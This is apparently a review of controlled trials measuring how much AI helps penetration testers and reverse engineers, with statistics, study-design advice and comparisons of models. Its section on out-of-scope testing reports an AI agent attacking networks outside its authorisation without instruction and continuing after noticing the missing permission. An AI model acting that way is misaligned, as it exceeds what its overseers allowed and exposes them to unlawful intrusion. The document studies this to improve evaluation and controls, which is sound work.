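Attacking a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in many countries, so participants need written authorisation before they start. It should list the systems they may attack, the permitted methods, the dates, and who to call if something goes wrong. The company hosting the practice network may also need to agree. A university or company ethics board should review the study, as one did for Yu and colleagues. They also told participants that their screens, conversations with AI and findings would be recorded.

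Each tester should have a separate copy of the target. On a shared network, one tester could change a password and lock everyone else out, or leave a back door that makes the next tester's attack easy. Isolation is harder for the AI group because their agent usually has to contact a model over the internet. A gateway can allow that connection and block all other traffic.

Written limits aren't enough to control an agent. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, one participant asked the agent to check its connection to two authorised parts of the network. The agent found another part, outside the agreed scope, and began testing it without further instruction. The researchers recommend enforcing the scope through technical controls such as a gateway, rather than relying only on instructions or supervision. A study can also measure overreach by putting dummy out-of-scope machines inside the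 isolated network, so that violations are visible but harmless.

Participants may also produce something that could do harm outside the study, such as a working attack on an unknown flaw in a real product. Before the first session, researchers should decide who will store it, who will tell the manufacturer about the flaw, and how to remove the attack from participants' computers. They should keep malware samples on isolated machines. If a prompt defeats a model's safeguards, they should report it to the model's developer and keep it from other participants.

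### From recordings to a locked dataset

A full record includes screens, commands, network traffic and, for the AI group, every prompt and answer. The timestamps must come from synchronized clocks so that researchers can tell whether the tester or the agent found a weakness first. Researchers should record both groups in the same way, since people may behave differently when watched.

The volume of logs can be overwhelming. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the 20 people with AI generated 106,593 log records, and evidence for one finding was often spread across several files. Checking is much faster if participants are asked to note the time and the relevant command for each finding. The logs may also contain passwords and personal information, so access should be limited. Yu and colleagues let only the research team see the raw data and identified participants by codes rather than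 names.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends monitoring withdrawals, completion rates and actual AI use during the study, and pausing if they cross limits set in advance. Someone outside the scoring team should monitor these figures, because they can reveal who had AI. After the last session, the researchers should save a copy of the data that can't be altered. People who don't know which group each participant was in should then apply the exclusion rules. The analyst should see the group assignments only after the exclusions are made.

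### What researchers can publish

Three of the 16 studies that interviewees discussed with Paskov and colleagues were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Published accounts can also be too vague to judge. One interviewee complained that developers often don't say whether participants had a day or a week to work. Disclosing the time limit would not help an attacker.

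Researchers have good reasons to withhold working attacks, unrepaired flaws and prompts that defeat safeguards. They may also keep the practice network private so that future models don't learn the answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Researchers who depend on a company for access to its model should get a contract that guarantees their right to publish, before either side knows whether the results are favorable.

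### A checklist for judging a finished study

The last column assumes that the tool really does help.

| Question | What a good study reports | If this went wrong, the measured uplift is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Did people accept either condition before learning theirs? | Withdrawals by group, with reasons | Too high or too low |
| Could participants use AI competently? | Earlier experience, training and a qualifying task | Too low for practised users |
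| What could the unaided group use? | A list of tools, including the search engine | Unclear, because the comparison is unclear |
| Did the unaided group use AI? | Controls on devices, network logs and admissions | Too low |
| Did the tool stay the same? | Exact versions, session dates and any changes | A mixture of different effects |
| Did the model refuse requests? | The number of refusals and the time lost | Lower than with fewer safeguards |
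| Did both groups have equal reasons to try? | Pay, bonuses and active hours by group | Too high if the unaided group gave up |
| Did scorers know who had AI? | How researchers hid the groups | Too high or too low, depending on the scorers' views |
| Did researchers choose the main outcome and exclusions in advance? | A dated public plan and every departure from it | Too high if they wanted a positive result |
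| Does the analysis include everyone assigned? | Results with and without exclusions | Too high or too low |
| Who paid, and who controlled publication? | Funding, free model access and the right to publish | Too high if the tool's seller had control |

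## Trials with penetration testers and other attackers

The best evidence on how much AI helps professional attackers comes from the experiment by Yu and colleagues, published in November 2026. They measured a large gain. RAND's trial with less skilled attackers and an earlier study by Meta, the developer of the Llama models, mostly found differences too small to distinguish from chance. The three studies used different people, tools, tasks and scores, which makes it harder to tell why their results differ.

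### What testers say about AI

Before the experiment, Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience. Of these, 103 worked in security jobs, and the median respondent had three years of hands-on testing experience. Nine in ten used AI in more than a quarter of their projects.

Respondents used AI much more than they trusted it to work alone. Of those who answered, 93% used it in more than a quarter of cases to analyse weaknesses and choose which to attack, but only 44% thought it could do this with little or no human checking. For extending an attack after the first break-in, the figures were 82% and 38%. About 87% of AI users said a person still had to intervene at some point, and 75% substantially checked the AI's output before acting on it. When Yu and colleagues asked all respondents to imagine an AI that could do the whole technical job, 85% said they would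 still keep a person involved, most often to control risk and keep the test within safe limits.

Some testers give the AI a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps. Of the 60 who mainly worked this way, 26 (43%) named straying beyond the scope or safety limits as one of their most frequent problems, compared with 17 (17%) of the other 99 AI users. Respondents could name only two problems, so part of this gap may arise because testers who delegate more have less trouble with other things. For instance, they were less likely to complain of unreliable attack code. Testers also chose how to work, so those who delegate more may take on different jobs.

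About 96% of the survey responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the available models, tools and rules differ from those elsewhere, so the survey is weak evidence of how common AI use is among testers worldwide. It is more useful for identifying what might go wrong in the experiment, where every participant with AI began by delegating the whole job to it.

### Forty testers on one network

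Yu and colleagues graded the 40 participants' experience from their CVs and documented projects, adding public profiles where they could find them. Each group of 20 had the same mixture:

| Experience | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive real-world testing or mock attacks | 3 | 3 |
| Sustained independent testing | 10 | 10 |
| Established hands-on testing | 6 | 6 |
| Practical testing projects | 1 | 1 |

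The researchers paired testers of the same level whenever they could. If a tester had several suitable partners, the researchers chose the one with the most similar testing background and experience of AI. Nobody took a timed pre-test, so two testers with similar CVs may still have differed a good deal in ability.

The practice network had an outer zone facing the internet and, behind a firewall, three internal zones for office work, operations and core systems. Participants received one address to start from and a statement of what they were authorised to attack. They had to discover everything else themselves.

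| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Mean findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Median findings | 14 | 2 |
| Mean high or critical findings | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Mean number of machines with a finding | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Testers with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Testers who went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

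Results in the unaided group were uneven. The median tester without AI made two findings in eight hours, but a few very strong testers raised the group's mean to 5.6. The ratio of aided to unaided findings is therefore 2.7 if we compare means and 7 if we compare medians. Both ratios are correct, but a vendor could quote the larger one without mentioning that the best performer worked without AI.

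Despite those few strong testers, the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. The tester who scored 158 must have been in one of the other two pairs, because nobody with AI scored above 135.

The sign test for this result is easy to check by hand. If AI made no difference, the 20 pairs could turn out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways. In one of these ways the person with AI wins every pair, in 20 ways they lose exactly one, and in 190 ways they lose exactly two. A two-sided test also counts the equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the total:

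> p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190) ÷ 1,048,576 = 422 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0004

The Holm correction for two outcomes doubles this to 0.0008, which agrees with the published statement that both corrected p-values are below 0.001.

### What the extra findings were worth

Participants with AI made more than twice as many high and critical findings as the unaided group, and these account for about 31 points of the 39-point difference between the groups' mean scores. To some extent, the agent also raised the number of findings by reporting trivial weaknesses that experienced testers don't bother with, so high and critical findings made up a smaller share of the assisted group's total (61%) than of the unaided group's (73%).

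Getting into the internal network matters more to most clients than the length of the list. All 40 testers broke into at least one machine in the outer zone, so scoring only the first break-in would have shown no uplift. At the next stage, AI access raised the share of testers with an internal finding by 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues give the totals for this outcome, not the result for each pair, but every possible arrangement of the 16 successes across the pairs gives an exact two-sided p-value between 0.002 and 0.021, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

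The 13 assisted testers who got in made findings on an average of 7.8 machines, and the three unaided testers who got in averaged 8.0. Testers who didn't get in averaged 1.9 machines with AI and 1.6 without. Almost all of the difference between the groups in machines with findings therefore comes from the number of testers who got in. AI may still have helped after that point, because the three who got in unaided were probably exceptional, and the agent may have helped more ordinary testers to match them.

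The unaided group also made 16 findings that the assisted group missed, including ten of high severity and one critical. In total, the testers with AI made 104 different findings and those without made 62, with 46 in common. One reason for the difference may be that people using the same agent tended to follow the same route. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached internal machines, 12 got in through the same web application. Two unaided testers got in through a network gateway, a route that no assisted tester used successfully. A client who hires several testers to get independent views may therefore get less variety if the testers all use the same agent.

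Yu and colleagues put the cost of the agent's model at roughly 50 yuan ($7) per participant, about 5% of what they paid participants. Checking three times as many claims could easily cost more.

### Testing outside the authorised scope

The agent also led many more testers to attack machines they had no permission to touch. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without (exact p = 0.00098). These figures fit only one breakdown of the pairs, in which only the person with AI attacked such machines in 14 pairs, only the person without AI did in one, both did in one, and neither did in four.

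Participants with AI made 505 out-of-scope actions, compared with 8 by those without it. Four people made 87% of the 505, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison without those four and their partners. They still found that 11 of 16 testers with AI went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 without it.

Testers with AI may have strayed more because they got further into the network and saw more machines that they weren't allowed to attack, but this can't be the whole explanation. Seven assisted testers made no internal findings, so at least two of the 15 who went out of scope were among them. The agent working alone also took 73 out-of-scope actions without making any internal findings.

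Having a person in charge sometimes made matters worse. In one session, the agent listed an out-of-scope network as a possible next target, and the tester selected it. The agent treated this as permission. It later identified the network as missing from the original authorisation, but continued because the tester had approved it. On a real job, the tester might have broken the law by making that choice.

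### How far the result extends

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested 40 people on one network, for eight hours, with one model and one agent. The single network is probably the most serious limit. Twenty pairs are enough to show that the gain on this network wasn't luck, but not how the gain varies between networks. If the web application that let in 12 of the 13 assisted testers had been secure, far fewer of them might have reached the internal machines. A network with several such weaknesses might have let in nearly everyone with AI.

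If the participants resembled the survey's respondents, most of them normally worked with AI, so part of the gain may reflect the difficulty of working without a tool they were used to. An employer whose testers already use an agent can't expect to gain as much by buying another one.

### RAND's trial with less skilled attackers

Aguirre and colleagues studied people below expert level, the group governments worry AI might turn into capable attackers. Half of the 157 participants had AI, and the challenges covered attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and using software flaws. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours. Some of the technically trained participants had a background in security.

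The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They came out over several months of 2025, so the trial estimates the effect of access to a mix of that year's models rather than to any single one.

The gains in completion of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants came from the easiest of the three attack chains. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The chatbots of 2025 therefore didn't enable these participants to carry out the harder attacks from start to finish in a day, but because of this floor effect, the completion rates provide little evidence about whether AI got them closer.

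RAND's estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. If the two skill groups were about the same size, each comparison would involve about 39 people with AI and 39 without, and the 95% margin of error could be as wide as 22 percentage points in either direction. With a margin that wide, the novices' gain of 18 points would be compatible with no effect and also with a gain of 40 points, which would be alarming. The difference between the two skill groups would be even less certain.

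The speed ratios, 2.2 for novices and 1.4 for technically trained participants, aren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. Refusals also slowed many participants, so the same models with fewer safeguards might have helped them more.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave beginners some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping them equally throughout. This is plausible, since a beginner who doesn't know how to start can learn a lot from a chatbot in ten minutes.

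However, equal help at every step could produce a similar pattern. Suppose people must pass each step of a chain to reach the next, and AI raises the chance of passing any step from 30% to 40%. The share of people who pass the first step rises by 10 points, the share who pass the first two by 7 points (from 9% to 16%), and the share who pass the first three by about 4. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could start some participants partway through the chain, with the access that the earlier steps would have given them.

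### Meta's experiment in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier study that Meta ran with 62 of its employees before releasing its Llama 3 models. The 31 experts had backgrounds such as professional attack testing, realistic hacking competitions or practical certificates, and the 31 novices had technical jobs but little or no experience of attacking systems.

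Each participant spent an hour trying to take control of a practice machine with web search but no AI. They then spent an hour on a second machine with Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, in a chat window. Half the participants in each group began with one machine and half with the other, so a difference in difficulty between the machines couldn't favour AI. The researchers divided each attack into four phases and checked the progress participants recorded against logs of their commands.

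| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with AI | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per comparable phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference in phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases without AI and 39 of 124 with it. None of them took full control of either machine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, described the result as insignificant uplift for both groups compared with having only the internet.

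The study's main weakness is that participants always used AI second. The novices had just spent an hour practising on a similar machine, which could explain their seven extra phases. Wan and colleagues also mention effects that may have worked against AI. Some sessions overran, which may have put participants under time pressure in the AI stage, and one participant waited for the model to finish long answers because observers were watching. The design can't separate any of these effects from the effect of AI. Giving half of each group AI in the first hour would have balanced most of them without extra work.

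Participants' own impressions were more favourable than their results. Twenty-two of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts felt they learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but these opinions were almost unrelated to how much time participants had saved.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It was an early trial with real experts, and it found no sign of a large gain from a 2024 chatbot on two easy machines. It can't rule out a moderate gain, and it provides no evidence about agents.

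### Why the results differ

| | Wan and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31 experts and 31 novices | 157 novices and technically trained people | 40 penetration testers |
| Tool | 2024 model as a chatbot | 2025 models as chatbots | 2026 model in a coding agent |
| Safeguards | Removed | On, with frequent refusals | On, but a model chosen because it seldom refuses |
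| Time | One hour in each condition | Eight hours | Eight hours |
| Task | One easy machine in each condition | Three attack chains | Open-ended test of a network |
| Main outcome | Phases completed | Chains completed | Findings and severity score |
| Measured effect of AI | None detectable | Small and mostly not significant | Large |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the RAND trial and the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Assuming equal skill groups, RAND's data on the easiest chain are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 40 points for novices or 27 for technically trained people. The gain in internal access among Yu's testers was 50 points. The comparison is rough, because completing a chain and reaching an internal machine are different achievements, but the gap is wide. The time limit doesn't explain the gap, because participants in both trials had eight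 hours.

Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. Counting findings gives an agent many chances to help, whereas a chain counts only if the participant finishes it. Almost everyone scored zero on RAND's two harder chains, which explains why they showed so little difference. But scoring alone can't explain the large gain in Yu's study, because testers with AI were also much more likely to reach an internal machine, which was a yes-or-no measure.

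Refusals probably reduced the gain in the RAND trial. They can't explain why Wan and colleagues detected no benefit in Meta's trial, because that trial used a version of Llama without safeguards.

The effect of skill is harder to assess. In RAND's estimates, less skilled people appear to gain more from AI. Yet Yu's professionals seem to have gained more than RAND's novices, perhaps because their better tool outweighed the effect of skill. Alternatively, experience may help more with an agent than with a chatbot, because an experienced tester can tell when the agent is wasting time and redirect it. Neither trial can test this idea, because neither gave the same tool to both beginners and experienced professionals.

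The two most likely explanations are that models improved and that agents replaced chatbots. Models were improving fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means the time a human expert would need. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a year. Yu and colleagues used an inexpensive model instead of a leading one, so the gap between their tool and RAND's was probably less than sixfold.

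A tester using a chatbot has to read each suggestion, run it, and paste back the result, whereas an agent can try dozens of commands while the tester reads a report. The three trials can't show how much this difference affected the results, because both chatbot trials used older models than the only agent trial. RAND's later retest, in which an agent solved the challenges that had defeated most participants, also changed both the model and the software. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some testers the newest model as a chatbot and others the same model as an agent.

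For a company that employs penetration testers, the experiment by Yu and colleagues is the most relevant of the three because its participants and tool most resemble the company's own. The earlier null results come from weaker tools used for different work, so they don't contradict the newer result and shouldn't reassure anyone about current agents.

### What AI developers report

AI developers test every major model's hacking ability before release, and some also ask security professionals to use the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* gave benchmark results for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, and said that trusted customers had used it to speed up their defensive work. Customers can judge whether a tool is worth having, but people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's studies of software developers showed.

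Some of the thresholds that developers use don't involve human users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two alternative conditions for rating a model's cyber capability "Critical", the company's term for an especially dangerous level. One is that the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. Developers can determine whether a model meets that condition by testing it alone, but not by running a trial that compares people with and without AI. Testing the model alone doesn't show how much a weaker model might help a skilled attacker.

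Amazon came closer to measuring uplift. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the model in practice environments from Hack The Box. Testers first let the model work alone, then gave it extra information where it had failed, and finally worked with it interactively. Krishna and colleagues report a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, "within 10% of human baseline", and conclude that the model didn't give moderately skilled attackers material uplift.

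The 10% figure is hard to interpret because the report doesn't explain how it combines task difficulty, attack efficiency and time saved. The report also doesn't give the number of testers or describe a group that did the same tasks without the model. A 10% gain could matter far less if it came from two testers who happened to do well than if it came from 200 professionals working under controlled conditions.

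The same report describes an independent uplift study, with nearly 800 participants, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study found that the model meaningfully helped participants plan radiological attacks, although it stayed below Amazon's overall threshold. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for such attacks.

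## Trials with reverse engineers and malware analysts

Most of the evidence on how AI affects reverse engineers comes from the trial by Basque and colleagues, in which novices gained a lot and experts showed no detectable change. Participants used models from 2024, mostly to explain one small piece of code at a time. Employers therefore need to know how reliable the result for experts is and whether it applies to current tools.

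### The survey and the two programs

Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 reverse engineers who had used language models in their work. About 43% were students, and 41% had more than three years' experience. Roughly two-thirds found the models only sometimes useful. Their most common request was for a summary of a function, a block of code that does one job and usually loses its descriptive name when the program is compiled.

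The researchers built the survey's six most common uses of AI into IDA Pro, a standard tool that translates machine code into something like readable source code. Participants could ask a model to summarise a function, recognise a published algorithm, rename a function or its variables, look for vulnerabilities, or explain a library function. They could also type questions into a chat window. The default model was GPT-4o.

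The trial used two programs of 26 functions each, a server that accepts commands and an encrypted file manager. Participants could read the code but not run it, and had to explain in writing how an attacker could read a secret file. In the file manager, a flawed command lets any user see a scrambled version of the administrator's encryption key. The key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

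Each of the 48 participants analysed both programs in random order, with AI assistance for one of them, chosen at random. They worked remotely on virtual desktops, which the researchers recorded. The recordings wouldn't show a chatbot on someone's phone, so participants could have used AI for both programs.

### Points per minute

Each program had seven one-point checkpoints, such as recognising the encryption method or noticing that the key was weak. A fully correct solution earned an eighth point. Two researchers marked all 96 write-ups independently and agreed on 753 of the 768 points.

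Participants stopped when they felt they understood the program, so the score alone would favour people who kept going, and the time alone would favour people who gave up. Basque and colleagues therefore combined the two:

> Understanding rate = points scored ÷ minutes spent

This measure rewards stopping early. Someone who spots two obvious features in ten minutes and quits scores 0.2 points per minute, while someone who solves the whole program in 80 minutes scores 0.1, even though the second person's report would be much more useful to an organisation under attack. The researchers had estimated that a novice would need two hours per program, but novices averaged about 70 minutes and three points, so many probably stopped well short of a solution. Everyone who finished received the same $50 gift card, which gave them little reason to continue.

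AI could raise the rate by helping people understand more or by leading them to stop sooner, and the published figures don't show which happened. Basque and colleagues report average scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices and describe them as results without AI. However, the results for each program imply exactly the same averages when sessions with and without AI are combined. If the description is right, AI left both groups' average scores unchanged, and the novices' gain came entirely from speed. More likely, the two averages include the sessions with AI. That would also explain why the novices' unaided rate appears as 0.06 in one place and 0.04 in another, since 0.06 is close to their average rate over both conditions.

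### What novices and experts gained

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). A randomly chosen novice session with AI would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen novice session without it about 69% of the time. Experts averaged about 0.08 points per minute, and their rate rose only marginally with AI.

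The novices' result is promising, but a difference in difficulty between the two programs may have distorted it. Novices averaged 3.79 points on the server and 2.46 on the file manager, and experts also scored more than a point lower on the file manager. If more novices had AI for the server than for the file manager, some of their apparent gain would come from the easier program. The paper doesn't report how many people had AI for each program. About 62% of all requests to the AI concerned the server, which could mean that more people had AI for it or that people asked more about it. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference in difficulty when they compared the unaided sessions, but a comparison of that size could easily miss a one-point difference. A mixed model that included the program's difficulty would account for this.

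### Did AI have no effect on experts?

Basque and colleagues give no p-value or confidence interval for the experts' change in rate, so readers have to estimate how large a gain the trial could have missed. With 24 sessions in each condition, a standard test has 80% power only if the difference is at least 0.8 standard deviations. The novices' results suggest a standard deviation of about 0.05 points per minute. If experts varied as much, the trial could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 0.04 points per minute, half their average rate.

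The 95% margin of error would be about ±0.03 points per minute. The data are therefore evidence against a doubling of experts' rate, but they are compatible with a loss of nearly a third or a gain of a third, which would easily justify a tool's price.

Each expert worked both with and without AI, but the main analysis treated the two sets of sessions as if they came from different people. Comparing each expert's two sessions, as in a crossover trial, would narrow the margin of error by about 30% if experts' rates on the two programs have a correlation of 0.5.

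Basque and colleagues also report that novices with AI reached expert level, because they found no significant difference between the two groups. But failing to detect a difference between 0.07 and 0.08 doesn't show that the groups are equal. They also didn't test whether novices gained more than experts. On the same rough assumptions, the difference between the two gains is about 0.03 points per minute, with a margin of error of about 0.04. Novices probably gained more, but this trial doesn't establish it.

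### Which AI functions helped and which misled

Participants asked for summaries most often, in 625 of 1,517 requests. Those who read a summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to have higher understanding rates. AI was especially good at recognising published algorithms, naming such functions correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. In their conference talk, Basque and colleagues showed the model summarising a block of unlabelled arithmetic in one sentence that identified it as a known cipher.

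Experts with AI were two to three times as fast on four functions that contained published algorithms, but took more than three times as long on two functions with custom code. EURECOM suggests that experts spent the time they had saved on the unfamiliar code. Alternatively, the AI's explanations of that code may have confused them. In either case, large effects on individual functions could cancel out over a whole program.

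The vulnerability finder did the clearest harm. People who used it more scored lower, although this may be partly because they turned to it when they were stuck. In three cases, the AI reported a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite memory) that did not exist. The three participants spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions involved and included the false flaw in their write-ups. According to the talk, all three submitted a wrong solution early.

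The talk reports these as three errors in 1,517 answers, which is less than 1%. But the participants made only 34 requests through the vulnerability finder, so the error rate for that function was nearly one in eleven. Even this rate may be too low, because it includes only the false reports that people believed, and one expert described rejecting another false report.

EURECOM states that experts were among those most affected, and that checking and recovering from such errors often cancelled out the time they saved elsewhere. It compares this with METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers. The explanation is reasonable, but three cases are too few to show that it accounts for the results of 24 experts. The number of write-ups containing a false claim about the program was also the same with and without AI, at ten each.

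The timing of questions may also matter. Eleven people typically asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it, and nine of them were among the ten fastest AI users. Asking early may have helped them, but people who don't understand a function also have to return to it and ask again. Some of the difference probably reflects skill, since the ten fastest users included five experts and the ten slowest only one. Researchers could test whether asking early helps by randomly assigning some participants to do it.

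Participants were much more positive about the AI than their results would suggest. Forty-four of the 48 agreed that it helped them understand functions faster, so at least 20 of the 24 experts did.

### Nine models on the same two programs

In October 2026, Doria and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the earlier trial, reported how well newer models analyzed the same two programs without human help. The models used IDA Pro through a software connection and, like the human participants, couldn't run the programs. The researchers scored each write-up on the original seven checkpoints, without the bonus point.

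They compared the models with the ten people who had the highest understanding rates on each program. The comparison was a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen margin. Their margin was one point:

> D = model's average score − top human group's average score
>
> Starting assumption: D ≤ −1, meaning that the model is at least one point worse
>
> Conclusion if the data make this implausible: D > −1, meaning that the model is non-inferior

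On the server, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 points and the top human group averaged 6.7, so D was 0.1. The lower 95% limit for D was about −0.3, which is above −1, so the model passed. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested as a group, averaged 1.5 points less than the top human group on the server. Their lower limit was −2.21, which is below −1, so they failed, mainly because of Gemini's low score.

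| | Server (out of 7) | File manager (out of 7) | Passed on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 | – |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 | – |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 | No |
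| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 | No |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 | No |

The three successful models took about 11 minutes per program. The top human group averaged 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager.

This comparison gave agents and people largely the same tasks and tools, which many such comparisons do not. However, the "top" people were those who earned points fastest, so a slow participant with a perfect score might not qualify. The ranking for each program also included all 48 people, each of whom had AI for one of the two programs. The top group therefore probably included people with and without AI, although Doria and colleagues describe it in one place as unassisted.

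The one-point margin gives every checkpoint equal weight, so a model could pass whether it missed the flaw that makes the attack possible or only failed to name a compression method. GPT-5.1 marked the write-ups and agreed with human markers on 94.5% of a sample of its decisions, which implies about 0.4 wrong marks per write-up. These errors matter less than the equal weighting because, at that size, they could change the result only if they consistently favoured the models.

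A more serious problem is that the programs and their source code were public before developers finished collecting training data for some of the models. Doria and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out earlier exposure. The participants' write-ups were never public, but the paper by Basque and colleagues lists the checkpoints for both programs, so some models may also have been trained on the marking scheme. Repeating the test on new programs of similar difficulty would show how much of the models' performance came from familiarity with the original ones.

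### What this means for experts

Doria's results are a good reason not to judge current tools by the earlier expert result. On the server, the three best models earned about 0.6 points per minute, roughly eight times the experts' average rate in the original trial. An expert who simply submitted one of these models' write-ups would have outperformed most of the experts in that trial, unless the models did well mainly because they had seen the programs before.

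A responsible analyst would read the write-up before submitting it, so the time saved depends on how long checking takes. Experts in the original trial averaged 67 minutes per program. If an agent takes 11 minutes, the expert saves time only if checking takes less than 56. Checking may be easy when the agent names the exact function that contains a flaw, but a convincing false report could take up all the time saved. Doria and colleagues tested the models without people, so they couldn't measure checking time or how often experts would catch an agent's mistakes.

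The two programs are also now too easy for a trial to measure how much an expert would add to the agent's answer. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 out of 7 on the server, so even a perfect expert could add only 0.2 points. A new trial would need harder programs that the models haven't seen.

Doria and colleagues also mention BINREX, an agent for analysing compiled programs that other researchers evaluated on 72 tasks, in a human study, and on malware in industrial use. They don't give the human study's design or results, so their description provides no estimate of uplift.

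### Students with a small local model

Some analysts can't send code to a commercial AI service because the code is confidential or their network has no internet access. In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) tested a model for such settings. They further trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 5,981 examples related to x86 assembly, the low-level code used on most PCs. The resulting model, REx86, runs on one high-end gaming graphics card.

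The participants were students near the end of a university course on malware. Lea and colleagues randomly assigned them to REx86, the original model or no AI, and gave them three hours to work out the purpose of a program written for the study. In the fictional scenario, the government has banned all mention of small mammals, and the program frames its victims by planting evidence that they love squirrels. Students with AI received code that their model had already annotated and could chat with the model.

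| | REx86 | Original model | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out the program's purpose | 53% | 31% | 33% |
| Average rating: AI helped me understand individual lines | 0.50 | −0.39 | – |
| Average rating: AI helped me understand the whole program | −0.13 | −0.67 | – |

The only significant result was that students rated REx86 higher than the original model for explaining individual lines (p = 0.031). The test looked only for an advantage to REx86, and the result wouldn't be significant after a Holm correction for the three ratings. Students without AI had nothing to rate, so the ratings can't show whether either model was better than no AI. On average, students with REx86 slightly disagreed that it helped them understand the program as a whole.

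The closest the study comes to measuring uplift is the difference between 53% (8 of 15 students with REx86) and 33% (3 of 9 without AI). The interval for this difference runs from about −20 to +60 percentage points. Lea and colleagues report a p-value of 0.916, but they tested in the wrong direction. The correct value is about 0.30, which is still far from significant.

Lea and colleagues also excluded 17 of the 63 participating students because of poor results in earlier assignments. Those results came before the experiment, so AI can't have influenced them, but researchers should set such a rule before seeing the data. Lea and colleagues describe their work as initial evidence and call for a repeat with professionals and real malware.

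Newer local models may offer considerably more help. The average score of Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single graphics processor, rose from 3.2 to 6.8 when Doria and colleagues gave it the server's complete translated code at once. With that score, it passed the non-inferiority test on the server, but it did not pass on the file manager.

### How closely these tasks resemble malware analysis

Most participants in the trial by Basque and colleagues agreed that the programs were representative of real software (39 of 48 according to the paper's text, 31 according to its table). Real malware is often much harder to understand. According to *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025), fully understanding a sample can take one to ten days, whereas sessions in the trial averaged 69 minutes.

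Large programs could be a particular problem for agents. On the server, the best models in Doria's study read nearly the whole program and rarely returned to a function, while people went back constantly. An agent can work this way only if the program fits in its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Doria and colleagues found that about 39% of the 1,000 Windows application files they examined were too large even for models with a million-token window.

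Malware authors also obfuscate their code to hide what it does. They may scramble its structure, encrypt it until it runs, or make it behave harmlessly when it detects an analyst's tools. Neither of Basque's programs used such methods, and the students' program used only a simple letter substitution. Obfuscation could remove the clearest benefit that Basque and colleagues found, because an obfuscated algorithm is harder to recognise. It could also make AI more valuable if an agent can write the scripts that undo it. SRE-Bench, a test from the evaluation company Vals AI, gives agents 262 programs built with and without obfuscation. It can measure how much obfuscation hinders an agent, but not how much it changes an analyst's gain from using one.

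Malware analysts can also run a sample on an isolated machine and watch what it does. This may quickly reveal which servers it contacts even without AI, so AI can add less on that question. Running a program also helps analysts catch AI mistakes. An analyst given a false report of a buffer overflow can send the program an oversized input and see whether it crashes. Basque's participants could only read the code, which probably made false reports more harmful than they would be for an analyst with a full set of tools.

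## Trials with security operations analysts and threat hunters

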